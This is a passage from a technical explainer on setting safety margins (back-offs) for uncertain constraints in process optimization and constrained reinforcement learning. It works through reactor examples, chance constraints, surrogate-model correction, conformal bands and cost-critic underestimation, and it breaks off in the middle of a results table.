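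5. Before live RL training begins, multiply the budget per episode by the planned number of episodes. If the total is more harm than anyone would accept, reduce the budget or the amount of live training, because an algorithm that works perfectly may still use all of it.

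## Setting a safety margin when outcomes are uncertain

A search can respect every limit at every step and still end exactly on one of them. This happens whenever a limit has a positive multiplier, because the objective would keep improving beyond it. If random errors are equally likely in either direction, a plant operated with its target at the limit will violate it about half the time, even with a correct model and a perfect optimizer. Engineers therefore set the target some distance inside the limit and call that distance a back-off.

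### What a margin costs

Suppose the reactor's temperature varies around its target with a normal error whose standard deviation is 0.1, or one degree. To stay within the limit of 2 95% of the time, the target has to be 1.645 standard deviations below that limit, at $2 - 0.1645 = 1.8355$. In general, a back-off $b$ tightens the limit $g(x) \le 0$ to $g(x) + b \le 0$.

The loss at the new target is 1.36 instead of 1, so the margin costs 36 dollars an hour at the price from the first section. The multiplier predicts most of this rise, since $2 \times 0.1645 = 0.33$. The remaining 0.03 arises because the loss gets steeper as the reactor moves away from its preferred temperature. (The random error also adds 0.01 to the average loss, wherever the target is.)

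| Time within the limit | Back-off in degrees | Loss at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 1.52 |
| 99.9% | 3.1 | 1.71 |

Raising the required probability of satisfying a constraint from 95% to 99.9% makes violations 50 times rarer but only about doubles the safety margin. This assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare.

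A safety margin has little effect on performance when the limit itself hardly affects the objective. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a simulated controller that heats a surface along a path and has to keep it below 800 K. With the controller's limit set to 800 K, the true temperature peaked at 805.8, 802.7 and 801.4 K on three paths. Lowering the limit to 787 K reduced the peaks to 796.3, 799.5 and 791.8 K and changed the average laser power by less than 0.5%. The temperature oscillated and reached the limit only at its peaks, so the margin lowered the peaks without changing the average. Even with the 13 K margin, though, the peak on one path was only 0.5 K below 800 K.

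### Reducing the variation first

Suppose better control halves the reactor's standard deviation to half a degree. If the target stays at 1.8355, the average loss falls by 0.0075, which is worth 75 cents an hour. But the same 95% reliability needs half the back-off, so the target can move up to 1.918, which saves another 18 dollars an hour. Control engineers call this "squeeze and shift". They reduce the variation first and then move closer to the limit, and nearly all the profit comes from the move.

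A back-off has to cover more than random disturbances. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) also lists errors in the controller's model and in its estimate of the plant's current state, as well as differences between the modeled limits and the real ones. It leaves the input limits unchanged because they usually represent real actuator limits.

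If the disturbances have a known maximum size, a margin can cover all of them. In *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025), the margin is the furthest the plant can deviate from its plan, multiplied by how strongly the constrained quantity responds to that deviation. Tightening a limit usually harms performance, so the method looks for the smallest margin that still covers every case. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so no finite margin covers them all, and the engineer has to choose the probability with which the limit should hold.

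### One limit at a time, or all of them together

That probability can apply to each limit separately or to the whole batch. With limits $g_i$ and time steps $t$, an individual chance constraint requires

$$\Pr\big[g_i(x_t) \le 0\big] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for each } i \text{ and } t,$$

whereas a joint chance constraint requires

$$\Pr\big[g_i(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } i \text{ and } t\big] \ge 1-\alpha .$$

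A batch with two limits at each of 12 time steps has 24 individual constraints. If each holds with 95% probability and the errors are independent, 71% of batches break at least one.

Dividing the permitted risk among the steps, as in the section on hard and soft limits, splits a joint constraint into individual ones. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, so allowing each of the 24 constraints a violation probability of $0.05/24$, or 0.21%, guarantees that all of them hold throughout the batch with at least 95% probability. With normal errors, the back-off grows from 1.645 to about 2.87 standard deviations. This margin may be larger than necessary if the errors are dependent. For example, if one error lasted the whole batch and affected both limits equally, all the violations would fall in the same few batches,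 and 1.645 standard deviations would be enough.

Published violation rates can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Bloor and colleagues define theirs as the share of episodes with any violation, and report 7.27% for an agent trained without a penalty and 0.03% for one trained with a penalty. Their plot covers 50 episodes of the reactor experiment, each with 60 steps. One bad episode would give a rate of 2%, while one bad step in 3,000 would give 0.03%, so the figures are probably shares of time steps. In that case, the first agent was outside its limits for about four steps per episode on average, and may have violated them in every episode.

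The multiples of the standard deviation above assume normal errors. Cantelli's inequality needs only the mean and the variance. For any distribution, a back-off of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

standard deviations keeps the probability of a violation at or below $\alpha$. For 5% this is 4.36 standard deviations, which would raise the reactor's loss to 2.06. For 0.21% it is almost 22, so the reactor would have to run 22 degrees below its limit. Margins this large are rarely acceptable, and researchers who use RL for process control have mostly tuned theirs on simulated batches instead.

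### Tuning back-offs on simulated batches

A CMDP could express a joint chance constraint directly by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode with a violation and setting the budget to $\alpha$, the allowed probability of a violation. But if about 99% of episodes must be free of violations, violations would be too rare for the algorithm to learn much from each batch of data. A back-off tightens the limit to a point that the policy reaches often, so each batch is more informative.

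Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, tuned back-offs for a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The policy sets the light and the inflow of nitrate, and earns reward mainly for the product at the end of the batch. Nitrate must stay at or below 800 mg/L, and the product must not exceed 1.1% of the biomass. Three growth parameters vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and the starting concentrations vary too. The procedure has five steps:

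1. Train a policy without back-offs.
2. Simulate batches with it. For each limit and time step, set a first back-off equal to the distance between the average of $g$ and a high percentile of $g$.
3. Multiply all the back-offs by one factor, and retrain the policy with a penalty for exceeding the tightened limits.
4. Simulate 500 batches and count those that stay within the original limits throughout.
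5. Change the factor by bisection and repeat, until the lower confidence bound on the share of good batches is 99%.

The confidence bound makes the test stricter than the target alone. At 99% confidence, all 500 batches have to pass, because a single failure lowers the bound to 98.7%. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.14% would pass the test only half the time. Simulating too few batches therefore reduces the amount of product, because the tuning has to make up for the uncertainty with a larger back-off. The final product concentration was 0.159 with back-offs and 0.172 without, a loss of 8%.

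This tuning also corrects for the small violations that the method's quadratic penalty leaves. Step 4 checks the original limits, so the back-off grows until it covers those violations too.

In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues gave each limit its own factor. They chose the factors by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Each trial retrains the previous trial's policy, and their examples needed no more than 13 trials. In a second test, they treated the bioreactor's equations as unknown. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, to data from eight batches, then trained the policy on this model.

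*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action. It adds a network for each limit that predicts the worst value of $g$ over the rest of the batch. The controller needs this prediction because it may have to act well before a limit is reached. The paper gives the example of a car accelerating towards a wall, where the driver has to brake long before reaching it. At each step, the controller looks for the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted worst value of $g$, plus the back-off, is at most zero for every limit.

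Because these back-offs are applied only when the controller picks an action, Pan and colleagues could tune them after training. They treated the share of good batches as a function of the back-offs and used Broyden's method, a root-finding algorithm that estimates slopes from earlier trials, to find back-offs that bring this share to the target. Besides the bioreactor, they tested the method on a simulated reactor that turns a substance A into B and then C over four hours. Its temperature had to stay below 420 K and its volume below 800 litres. They considered these limits harder to meet, so they aimed for only 90% good batches.

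| Test | Target for violations | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Lost product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues: bioreactor, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | 2% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues: bioreactor, learned model | 5% | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues: bioreactor | 1% | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues: four-hour reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | 22% |

Petsagkourakis and colleagues measured these rates on 1,000 simulated batches, and Pan and colleagues used 400 for the bioreactor. A rate of 1% in 400 batches means about four failures, so the true rate could be above 2%.

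Back-offs sacrificed little product in the bioreactor with known equations but 22% of it in the four-hour reactor, which still violated its temperature limit in 9% of batches. Pan and colleagues describe that limit as a safety limit, and by that standard 9% is far too many. To be safe, the reactor would need an even larger back-off or less variation.

### When the simulator is a learned model

These studies assume that the simulator behaves like the plant. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) object to this assumption in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*. Their method fits a Gaussian process to data from 32 batches. It uses the model's uncertainty to set the back-offs, through Cantelli's inequality, and adds a penalty to the reward for entering states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

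Mowbray and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process in which microalgae make lutein over six days, with three limits and 5% uncertainty in the parameters. They aimed to break any limit in at most 0.1% of batches, and used Boole's inequality to split that 0.1% equally among the three limits. Under Cantelli's inequality, the safety margin, or back-off, for each limit must then be 55 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for normal errors. They therefore multiplied each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1, tuned by Bayesian optimization. Once the factor is below 1, Cantelli's guarantee no longer applies, so the evidence for safety comes entirely from the simulated batches.

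All 500 test batches met every limit, both in the learned model and in the process that produced the data. The objective was 15.23, compared with about 16.6 for a fixed plan that ignored the uncertainty and broke a limit in 93% to 95% of batches. This is strong evidence that the back-offs worked, but 500 batches are too few to confirm the target violation rate of 0.1%. At 95% confidence, they show only that the true rate is below 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 batches without a violation.

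### Whether the comparison with MPC is fair

Pan and colleagues also ran a nonlinear MPC controller, which broke a limit in 53% of bioreactor batches and 66% of batches in the four-hour reactor. They conclude that their method handles constraints more effectively than MPC, but their MPC controller used average parameter values and had no back-offs. Any controller set up that way would operate at the limits and cross them about half the time. Q-learning without back-offs broke a limit in 82% of bioreactor batches, more than MPC, and in 44% of batches in the other reactor, fewer than MPC. Only adding back-offs to Q-learning reduced the rates to 1% and 9%.

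*Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019), which shares two authors with Pan's paper, had already described a better benchmark, an MPC controller with back-offs tuned over 16 rounds of simulation. It controlled the same bioreactor model, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of product to biomass. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Mowbray and colleagues included such a controller in their tests.

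In the lutein study, MPC met all the limits in 14.8% of batches and had a lower objective than RL (11.58 versus 15.23). Mowbray and colleagues attribute the low objective mainly to the solver, which often found no feasible plan and minimized the violation instead. They acknowledge that their benchmark does not represent the best available MPC, and that they cannot tell how much of the advantage came from RL and how much from the model of uncertainty.

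RL's one clear advantage was speed. Pan and colleagues' controller needed 0.03 seconds to choose an action, and MPC needed 0.4. This difference matters little for a reactor that gets a new instruction every 24 minutes, but it could matter for a machine that needs instructions more often. The studies show that back-offs can reduce an RL policy's violations to a chosen rate in simulation, but not that RL uses a margin better than MPC does.

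### Margins on a budget

A back-off can also tighten the budget of an ordinary CMDP. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) considers a home whose energy use depends on an electric car with uncertain needs. The total cost of an episode may exceed its budget $d$ with a probability of at most $\eta$, and this has to hold for every probability distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expected one. The method replaces this requirement with a limit of $d - \delta$ on the expected cost, where

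$$\delta = \epsilon L\sqrt{n} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{\eta}} .$$

The first term allows for the distribution being wrong, where $L$ is the sensitivity of the cost and $n$ is the number of days. In the second term, $B$ measures how much the cost varies between episodes. Any algorithm that can handle an expected-cost budget can then enforce the chance constraint. To learn how much the cost varies, the method trains critics that estimate the whole distribution of the cost instead of only the average.

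The two policies from the section on hard and soft limits show what the second term does. Policy A has a cost of 9 in every batch, and policy B has a cost of 800 in one batch out of 100. Both meet a chance constraint with a budget of 10 and $\eta = 0.05$. Policy A's cost never varies, so its $\delta$ is zero and it passes the tightened test. Policy B's cost has a standard deviation of about 80, so its $\delta$ is about 356 and it fails the test. The test is stricter than the chance constraint requires, but in this case the extra strictness rules out a policy that may wreck the reactor.

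A safety margin that covers uncertainty about the plant should shrink as data come in. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) proves such a result for plants with linear dynamics and a quadratic loss. The controller learns the dynamics while it operates and satisfies its chance constraints at every step. Its regret, the total extra loss compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so the average extra loss per step roughly halves each time the running time quadruples. The part of the margin that covers random disturbances remains however much the controller learns.

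### How margins fail

Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn that back-offs can be so large that no feasible solution remains. Suppose product quality requires the reactor to stay above 1.7, while the equipment still limits it to 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and 95% reliability on each side, the target would have to be both above 1.8645 and below 1.8355, which is impossible. The only remedies are to reduce the variation, accept lower reliability or widen the band. Cantelli's margins would require a band at least 0.87 wide, although 0.33 is enough if the errors are normal. An MPC solver reports the conflict as infeasibility. Training a policy with penalties produces a compromise without flagging the conflict, so the developer has to notice that larger back-offs no longer reduce the violations.

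A margin tuned on an inaccurate simulator can be much too small. If the real reactor runs one degree hotter than the simulated one, a back-off meant for 5% violations allows 26%, and one meant for 1% allows 9%. Simulating more batches gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's violation rate but doesn't correct this error. Mowbray and colleagues expect their policy to do worse if a batch starts from a state that is poorly represented in the training distribution.

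Bloor and colleagues trained two RL agents to hold a reactor's temperature while the feed temperature varied between 330 and 370 K. One agent reacted more aggressively to disturbances and did better within that range. At 375 K, outside the training range, its reaction caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature, and the more cautious agent did better. A back-off tuned within the training range would not have allowed for that spike.

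Simulated batches can also miss rare events. If a cooling pump fails in one batch out of 1,000, a set of 1,000 simulated batches has a 37% chance of containing no failures. If the simulator leaves out pump failures, none will appear in any batch. Even when a failure does appear, a policy can still meet a 99% target. Repeated tuning also makes it more likely that a bad policy is approved. If each of 13 trials has a 1% chance of approving one, the chance of at least one wrong approval can be as high as 13%, by Boole's inequality, so the chosen policy needs to be tested on a fresh set of batches. And if a pump failure heats the reactor by 50 degrees, a back-off of two or three degrees won't prevent the damage.

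## Optimizing against a constraint learned from data

A back-off covers errors that don't depend on which operating point the optimizer picks. When the limit comes from a fitted model, the errors and the choice are no longer independent. The optimizer searches for points that the model predicts are feasible, and a point can be predicted feasible because of the model's error there. Engineers face this problem when a surrogate replaces a slow simulation, and RL researchers face it when a cost critic estimates a policy's cost.

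### How a search finds the model's errors

Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate designs, all of which exceed a limit by 0.1. The engineer predicts the excess using a fitted model whose errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A design looks feasible if its error is below −0.1, which happens 16% of the time, so about 16 designs look feasible. The search picks the cheapest of these, which violates the limit. The chance that it correctly finds no feasible design is about three in 100 million.

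Over all 100 designs the errors cancel, but among the 16 that pass they average about −0.15. A model's average error on fresh data, the usual test, doesn't reveal this. A more thorough search makes the problem worse, raising the chance of accepting a violator from 16% with one candidate to 82% with ten.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that optimizers seek out extreme points and so systematically exploit even small errors in a learned constraint. Misener and Biegler add in *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization* that the search will probably move into regions the data doesn't cover, where the errors are largest. One precaution they mention is to confine the inputs to the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every sample.

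Another precaution is to learn less of the model from data. A surrogate for a whole plant will probably violate the conservation of mass when it extrapolates. Engineers can instead fit surrogates to single units and connect them with exact balance equations, so that mass balances hold across the plant. If they fit surrogates only to physical properties, such as how a mixture splits into vapour and liquid, the balances hold inside each unit too. Misener and Biegler note that this makes the optimization problem larger, and errors in the surrogate can still stop the optimization from converging.

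### Correcting the model with plant measurements

Modifier adaptation is a way to run real-time optimization with a model that everyone knows to be wrong. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces the idea to work by Roberts in 1978. After each move, the engineer measures the plant and adjusts the model so that it agrees with the plant at the current settings $u_k$. If $g$ is the model's prediction of a constraint and $g_p$ the plant's true value, the next optimization uses

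$$g(u) \;+\; \big[g_p(u_k) - g(u_k)\big] \;+\; \big[\nabla g_p(u_k) - \nabla g(u_k)\big]^\top (u - u_k).$$

The first bracket corrects the value and the second corrects the slope. The objective gets a slope correction as well.

The reactor's true limit is $x - 2 \le 0$, but suppose the model has it as $0.8x - 1.8 \le 0$. The model then allows $x = 2.25$, which is two and a half degrees too hot. The engineer measures an excess of 0.25 there, where the model predicted zero, so he adds 0.25 to the model's constraint and optimizes again. If he keeps correcting only the value, $x$ goes to 1.94, then 2.016, then 1.996. If he also corrects the slope, $x$ reaches 2 in one move.

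Value corrections alone can also fail. If the model's slope were 0.4 instead of 0.8, each correction would overshoot and the settings would swing across the limit by growing amounts. Applying only half of each correction would make the swings die out. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) recommends this kind of filtering to avoid excessive corrections and reduce the effect of measurement noise.

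Correcting the objective's value does not move its minimum, because the correction only adds a constant. If the equipment limit were far away and the model put the best temperature at 2.5 when it was actually 3, the plant would stay at 2.5 however often the engineer measured the loss. Correcting the slope would move it to 3.

Ordinary real-time optimization refits the model's parameters. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) explains that this reaches the plant's optimum only if some choice of parameters gives the model the same optimum as the plant. A model that leaves out a side reaction may have no such parameters. Modifier adaptation avoids this requirement by correcting the optimization problem directly. According to *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, Francois and colleagues), it can reach the plant's optimum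 on convergence even if the model's structure is wrong.

The qualification "on convergence" matters because the correction formula does not prevent earlier setpoints from overheating the reactor, as the first one did. Until the corrections settle, the engineer needs a back-off or limits on each move, such as those Bunin and colleagues derived for experiments on a running plant.

The plant's slopes are also hard to measure. If two operating points are one degree apart ($\Delta x = 0.1$) and each reading of the constraint has an error of 0.02, the estimate of a slope whose true value is 1 has an error of about 0.28. As the search converges, successive points get closer together and the estimate gets worse. Marchetti (2009) therefore derived an upper bound on the slope error and used it as an extra constraint on the next operating point. The plant keeps moving towards the optimum, but only to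 points from which the engineer can still estimate the slopes accurately.

### Staying where the surrogate has been checked

A designer can make the same corrections using a slow but trustworthy simulation instead of a real plant. Trust-region methods also limit the length of each move. The optimizer works on the fast surrogate within a small box around the current point, then runs the detailed model once at the new point and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. It enlarges the box if the prediction was good and shrinks it if the prediction was poor. The trust region in CPO instead limits how far a policy can change.

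Agarwal and Biegler, in *A Novel Filter Trust-Region Algorithm for Constrained Optimization Using Reduced Order Modeling*, combine this with a filter like IPOPT's. The filter uses the violation and objective computed by the detailed model, so the surrogate's prediction that a point is feasible does not count in its favour. In the example of the 100 designs, such checks would find the designs that violate the constraint one at a time, and after about 16 checks the search would correctly report that no design is feasible. Errors in a smooth surrogate are similar at neighbouring points, so each check also corrects the surrogate's predictions nearby.

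Agarwal and Biegler's algorithm starts with value corrections, which need only one run of the detailed model per point. It switches to slope corrections when the search stops improving. They tested it on a process that separates carbon dioxide from nitrogen using a solid that adsorbs the carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. They optimized two pressures, two step times and the feed velocity to recover as much carbon dioxide as possible at a purity of at least 50%.

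With value corrections, the search kept lengthening the pressurization step and stalled after 35 iterations. Once the slope corrections began, the step time fell to its lower bound of 35 seconds. After 51 iterations and 1.36 hours of computing, the search ended at a local optimum with 97.3% recovery and 50.01% purity. Agarwal and Biegler infer that the surrogate's slope for step time had the wrong sign, so it predicted that a longer step would help when a shorter one would. A surrogate can therefore match the detailed model's values exactly at every point the search visits and still lead the search in the wrong direction because its slope is wrong.

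Misener and Biegler state that the trust-region filter converges to a local optimum of the detailed model with any surrogate, though a poor surrogate requires more runs of the detailed model. Researchers have applied the method to power plants, heat exchanger networks and refinery optimization. The open-source modelling package Pyomo has a beta solver, the *Trust Region Framework Method Solver*, that includes the filter and a 2026 alternative called a funnel. The funnel replaces the filter's list of recorded points with a single, shrinking cap on the constraint violation. The solver assumes that the detailed model is twice differentiable. Ovalle and colleagues object that trust-region filters also assume noise-free data and unlimited access to the true function, which many applications lack.

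### Widening the constraint by a calibrated error band

Ovalle and colleagues designed their method for an engineer who has a fixed set of measurements and can't obtain more during the search. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's past errors into a band around its next prediction. The steps for a continuous quantity are:

1. Train a model $\hat h(x)$ on most of the data.
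2. Train another model, $\hat u(x)$, to predict how large the error of $\hat h$ will be at $x$.
3. On data that neither model has seen, divide each actual error by its predicted size.
4. Find the value $q$ that about 90% of these ratios do not exceed. With 200 points, it is the 181st smallest.
5. Require the whole band $\hat h(x) \pm q\,\hat u(x)$ to meet the limit.

If a design needs a product flow of at least 50 and the model predicts 52 with an expected error of 1.5, then $q = 1.6$ gives a lower edge of $52 - 1.6 \times 1.5 = 49.6$, so the optimizer must reject the design. The band is a back-off that grows where the model tends to be inaccurate.

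The main test was the design of a membrane reactor that turns methane into benzene and hydrogen. The optimizer chose the methane flow, the sweep gas flow, the temperature, and the tube's diameter and length to minimize cost, subject to a product flow of at least 50. A set of differential equations stood in for the real reactor. Ovalle and colleagues sampled 1,000 designs from it, added measurement noise, and solved 100 optimization problems with different randomly drawn costs.

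The study compared three ways of using the data: a single learned constraint, an ensemble of 5 to 50 models in which at least 90% had to predict that a design was feasible, and the conformal band. It repeated the comparison with neural networks and three types of decision-tree model. The target was for at least 90% of the optimized designs to be feasible in the true reactor.

The conformal method met the target with all four types of model. The single learned constraints missed it every time, and the ensembles came close only with neural networks. The conformal method's objective was about 7% worse than that of the other neural-network methods, but it ran about a hundred times faster than the ensembles, which need a copy of the constraint for every model.

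Accuracy alone does not explain these results. The single neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in product flow, but its optimized designs still fell short. The conformal method set aside 200 of the 1,000 samples for calibration, which made its network less accurate, but its designs were safer.

In another test, the optimizer assembled the cheapest food basket that met nutritional needs and a learned standard of palatability. Again, only the conformal method reached 90%, at an extra cost of about 1%. This evidence is weaker because Ovalle and colleagues had no true measure of palatability and used a larger neural network instead.

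### Whether optimization disturbs the calibration

Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage for a design drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration data, but an optimizer does not choose designs at random. To extend the guarantee to the optimizer's choices, Ovalle and colleagues assume that passing the widened constraint is independent of whether the band contains the true value, both among truly feasible designs and among infeasible ones.

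For infeasible designs, this assumption can hold only if the constraint is already perfect, meaning that no infeasible design ever passes. A design passes only if its whole band lies at or above 50. An infeasible design has a true flow below 50, so if it passes, its band has missed the true flow. But the assumption requires the band to contain the true flow for at least 90% of the infeasible designs that pass. Assuming that none pass is stronger than the conclusion the theorem is supposed to establish.

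In the example of 100 designs from the start of this section, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a 90% band extends 0.16 on either side of the prediction. With this band, a given violator passes only 0.4% of the time. A search over 100 violators still has a 34% chance of finding one that passes, and a search over 1,000 has a 98% chance. The band has its stated reliability for each design, but the search selects for designs whose true values fall outside it.

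Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption could fail if the optimizer favours regions where the band is unreliable, but they argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. They checked it on 1,000 fresh random designs, where the band contained the true value for 95.4% of the feasible designs and 89.3% of the infeasible ones. This confirms the calibration on random designs but doesn't test whether it holds for designs the optimizer selects.

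The main experiment provides better evidence because it evaluated optimized designs, and at least 90% of them were feasible. For this reactor, then, optimization did not make the band unreliable. A smooth function of five variables gives an optimizer far fewer independent errors to exploit than 1,000 unrelated candidates do. The 100 problems also shared one trained model and one calibration set, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary with new data. A constraint with thousands of inputs would need its own test on optimized points.

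If the model is poor, the band may also become so wide that no design passes, but an engineer would at least notice this failure.

### Why a cost critic needs the right level

In RL, the cost critic serves as the surrogate. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, point out that errors in the cost critic do more harm than errors in a reward critic. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but a cost critic has to estimate the cost itself accurately, because the constraint compares that cost with a fixed budget.

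Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 30, policy B earns 8 at a cost of 20, and the budget is 25. The algorithm should choose B, because A is over budget. If the reward critic halves every reward, A still ranks above B on reward and the choice does not change. If the cost critic halves every cost, B still has the lower estimated cost, but A's estimate falls to 15, which is within budget. The algorithm then chooses A and exceeds the budget by 5.

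Training tends to produce errors in this direction. When a policy is over budget, the algorithm looks for actions with a low estimated cost, and some estimates are low by mistake. If $\epsilon_a$ is the zero-mean error in the estimated cost $Q_C(s,a)$ of action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

If ten actions each have a true cost of 20 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate averages 12.3. The critic's training target for a state is the observed cost plus its own estimate for the next state, so an underestimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

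Gao, Ding and colleagues measured this bias in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025). They ran policies for 1,000 episodes, averaged the costs that followed from various states and compared these averages with the critic's estimates. Both CPO and the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues consistently underestimated the cost during training. This underestimation may also help explain CPO's violations, along with its linear approximations and sampling noise.

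### Remembering where costs occurred

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, raises the critic's estimates near places where the policy has incurred costs before. It stores a compressed description of every recent state with a positive cost. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and adds up their similarities, where a stored state at distance $l$ contributes

$$\frac{0.001}{l^2 + 0.001}.$$

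An identical state adds 1 to the sum, and a state at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. The normalized square root of the sum becomes an extra cost in the critic's training target.

MICE adjusts the weight on this extra cost by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs that accumulated in recent episodes. It raises the weight when the critic underestimates these costs and lowers it when the critic overestimates them. The weight also shrinks during training so that the critic can converge to the true cost.

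In eight simulated tasks with six runs each, MICE had far fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, at a similar reward, and its critic's bias approached zero. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing MICE's memory with a constant added to the cost estimate. The resulting policies earned less reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A uniform margin therefore worked less well than using information about where the critic was wrong.

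The simulators in these tests reported every cost without noise. Gao and colleagues warn that real costs may be noisy, which could fill the memory with harmless states. They suggest storing a state only if its expected future cost exceeds a threshold, which averages out single bad readings. But expected cost is itself an estimate, so the memory would partly depend on the accuracy it is meant to improve.

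### Pessimistic ensembles

MICE needs new episodes to measure its bias. In offline RL, the algorithm has only a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything out. Guo and colleagues address this setting by training several cost critics and using

$$\text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

of their estimates to decide whether a policy is safe. If five critics estimate a policy's cost at 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation 2.8. With $k = 1.5$ the pessimistic estimate is 26.2, so a policy with a budget of 25 counts as unsafe, although its average estimate is within the budget.

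DRCORL improves only the reward while the estimated cost is well below the budget, and reduces only the cost when the estimate is well above it. Near the budget, it combines the reward and cost gradients so that neither undoes the other. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour, which keeps the policy close to the data the critics were trained on.

Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with six offline methods on four running tasks with a speed limit. The table includes two of the six: CPQ, which also estimates costs pessimistically, and BCQ-Lag, which uses a multiplier. Rewards are relative to the recorded episodes, and a cost above 1 exceeds the budget.

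| Task | DRCORL: reward | DRCORL: cost | CPQ: reward | CPQ: cost | BCQ-Lag: reward | BCQ-Lag: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.89 | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 8.40 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 14.7 | 1.06 | 63.9 |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 14.9 |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

DRCORL stayed within the budget on all four tasks. CPQ shows that a pessimistic method can perform poorly or exceed the budget. Its policy did worse than the worst recorded episode on Ant and exceeded the budget almost fifteenfold on HalfCheetah. The comparison does not separate the effect of DRCORL's ensemble from that of staying close to the recorded behaviour.

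An ensemble measures disagreement between models, so it protects against errors that differ from model to model but not against gaps in the data they share. If the recorded episodes never show a robot falling over, all five critics may rate a risky movement as low-risk, and the standard deviation adds almost nothing. This weakness appeared in the reactor study, where most ensembles missed the 90% target even with 50 models.

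### Cost in a learned world model

A world model is a learned simulator. The algorithm collects some real episodes, fits the model to them and then trains the policy mostly on episodes that the model generates. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) added cost predictions to a world model for teams of agents. On the median StarCraft task, the stronger of two methods without a world model needed ten to twenty times as many real interactions to match this method's cost and win rate. The tradeoff is that the policy trains only on predicted costs.

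Shmueli and Shperberg compared a model's predicted costs with the real costs over 14 steps in 18 training runs. The model underestimated the cost in 17 runs, and in the remaining run the real cost was close to zero. In two settings, a StarCraft battle and a simulated running robot, it underestimated the cost by about a third.

They also proved where such a gap comes from. If $J_C$ is the real discounted cost over $H$ steps and $\hat J_C$ the predicted one, then

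$$J_C - \hat J_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

Here $B_c$ is the average error in predicting the cost of the current step. $B_V$ is the error from predicting the wrong next state, measured by its effect on the remaining cost. In the StarCraft battle, $B_c$ was under 1% of the real cost, so nearly all the shortfall came from predicting the wrong states. A developer who tested only the cost predictor would have found it accurate.

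A back-off sized from these errors was useless. The bound multiplies the error in predicting states by 83, so any error above 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the back-off larger than the biggest possible gap. The training data were not enough to establish that the error was below 0.16.

Shmueli and Shperberg instead update the multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes. Suppose the budget is 25 and the model predicts only two thirds of the real cost. A multiplier updated from predicted costs settles when the prediction reaches 25, at a real cost of 37.5, while one updated from measured costs can settle only when the real cost is within 25. The policy still relies on the world model to estimate which actions have lower costs and by how much. If the model underestimates every cost by the same factor, the policy's updates don't change, because the algorithm standardizes the cost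 estimates first. Other errors can distort the updates, even when the model ranks the actions correctly in every state. For example, it may shrink the cost differences between actions more in some states than in others.

They tested several multiplier rules in a StarCraft battle with eight units per side and a limit of zero casualties. The results are averages over three runs:

| Multiplier on cost | Cost per battle | Battles won | Final multiplier |
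|---|---|---|---|
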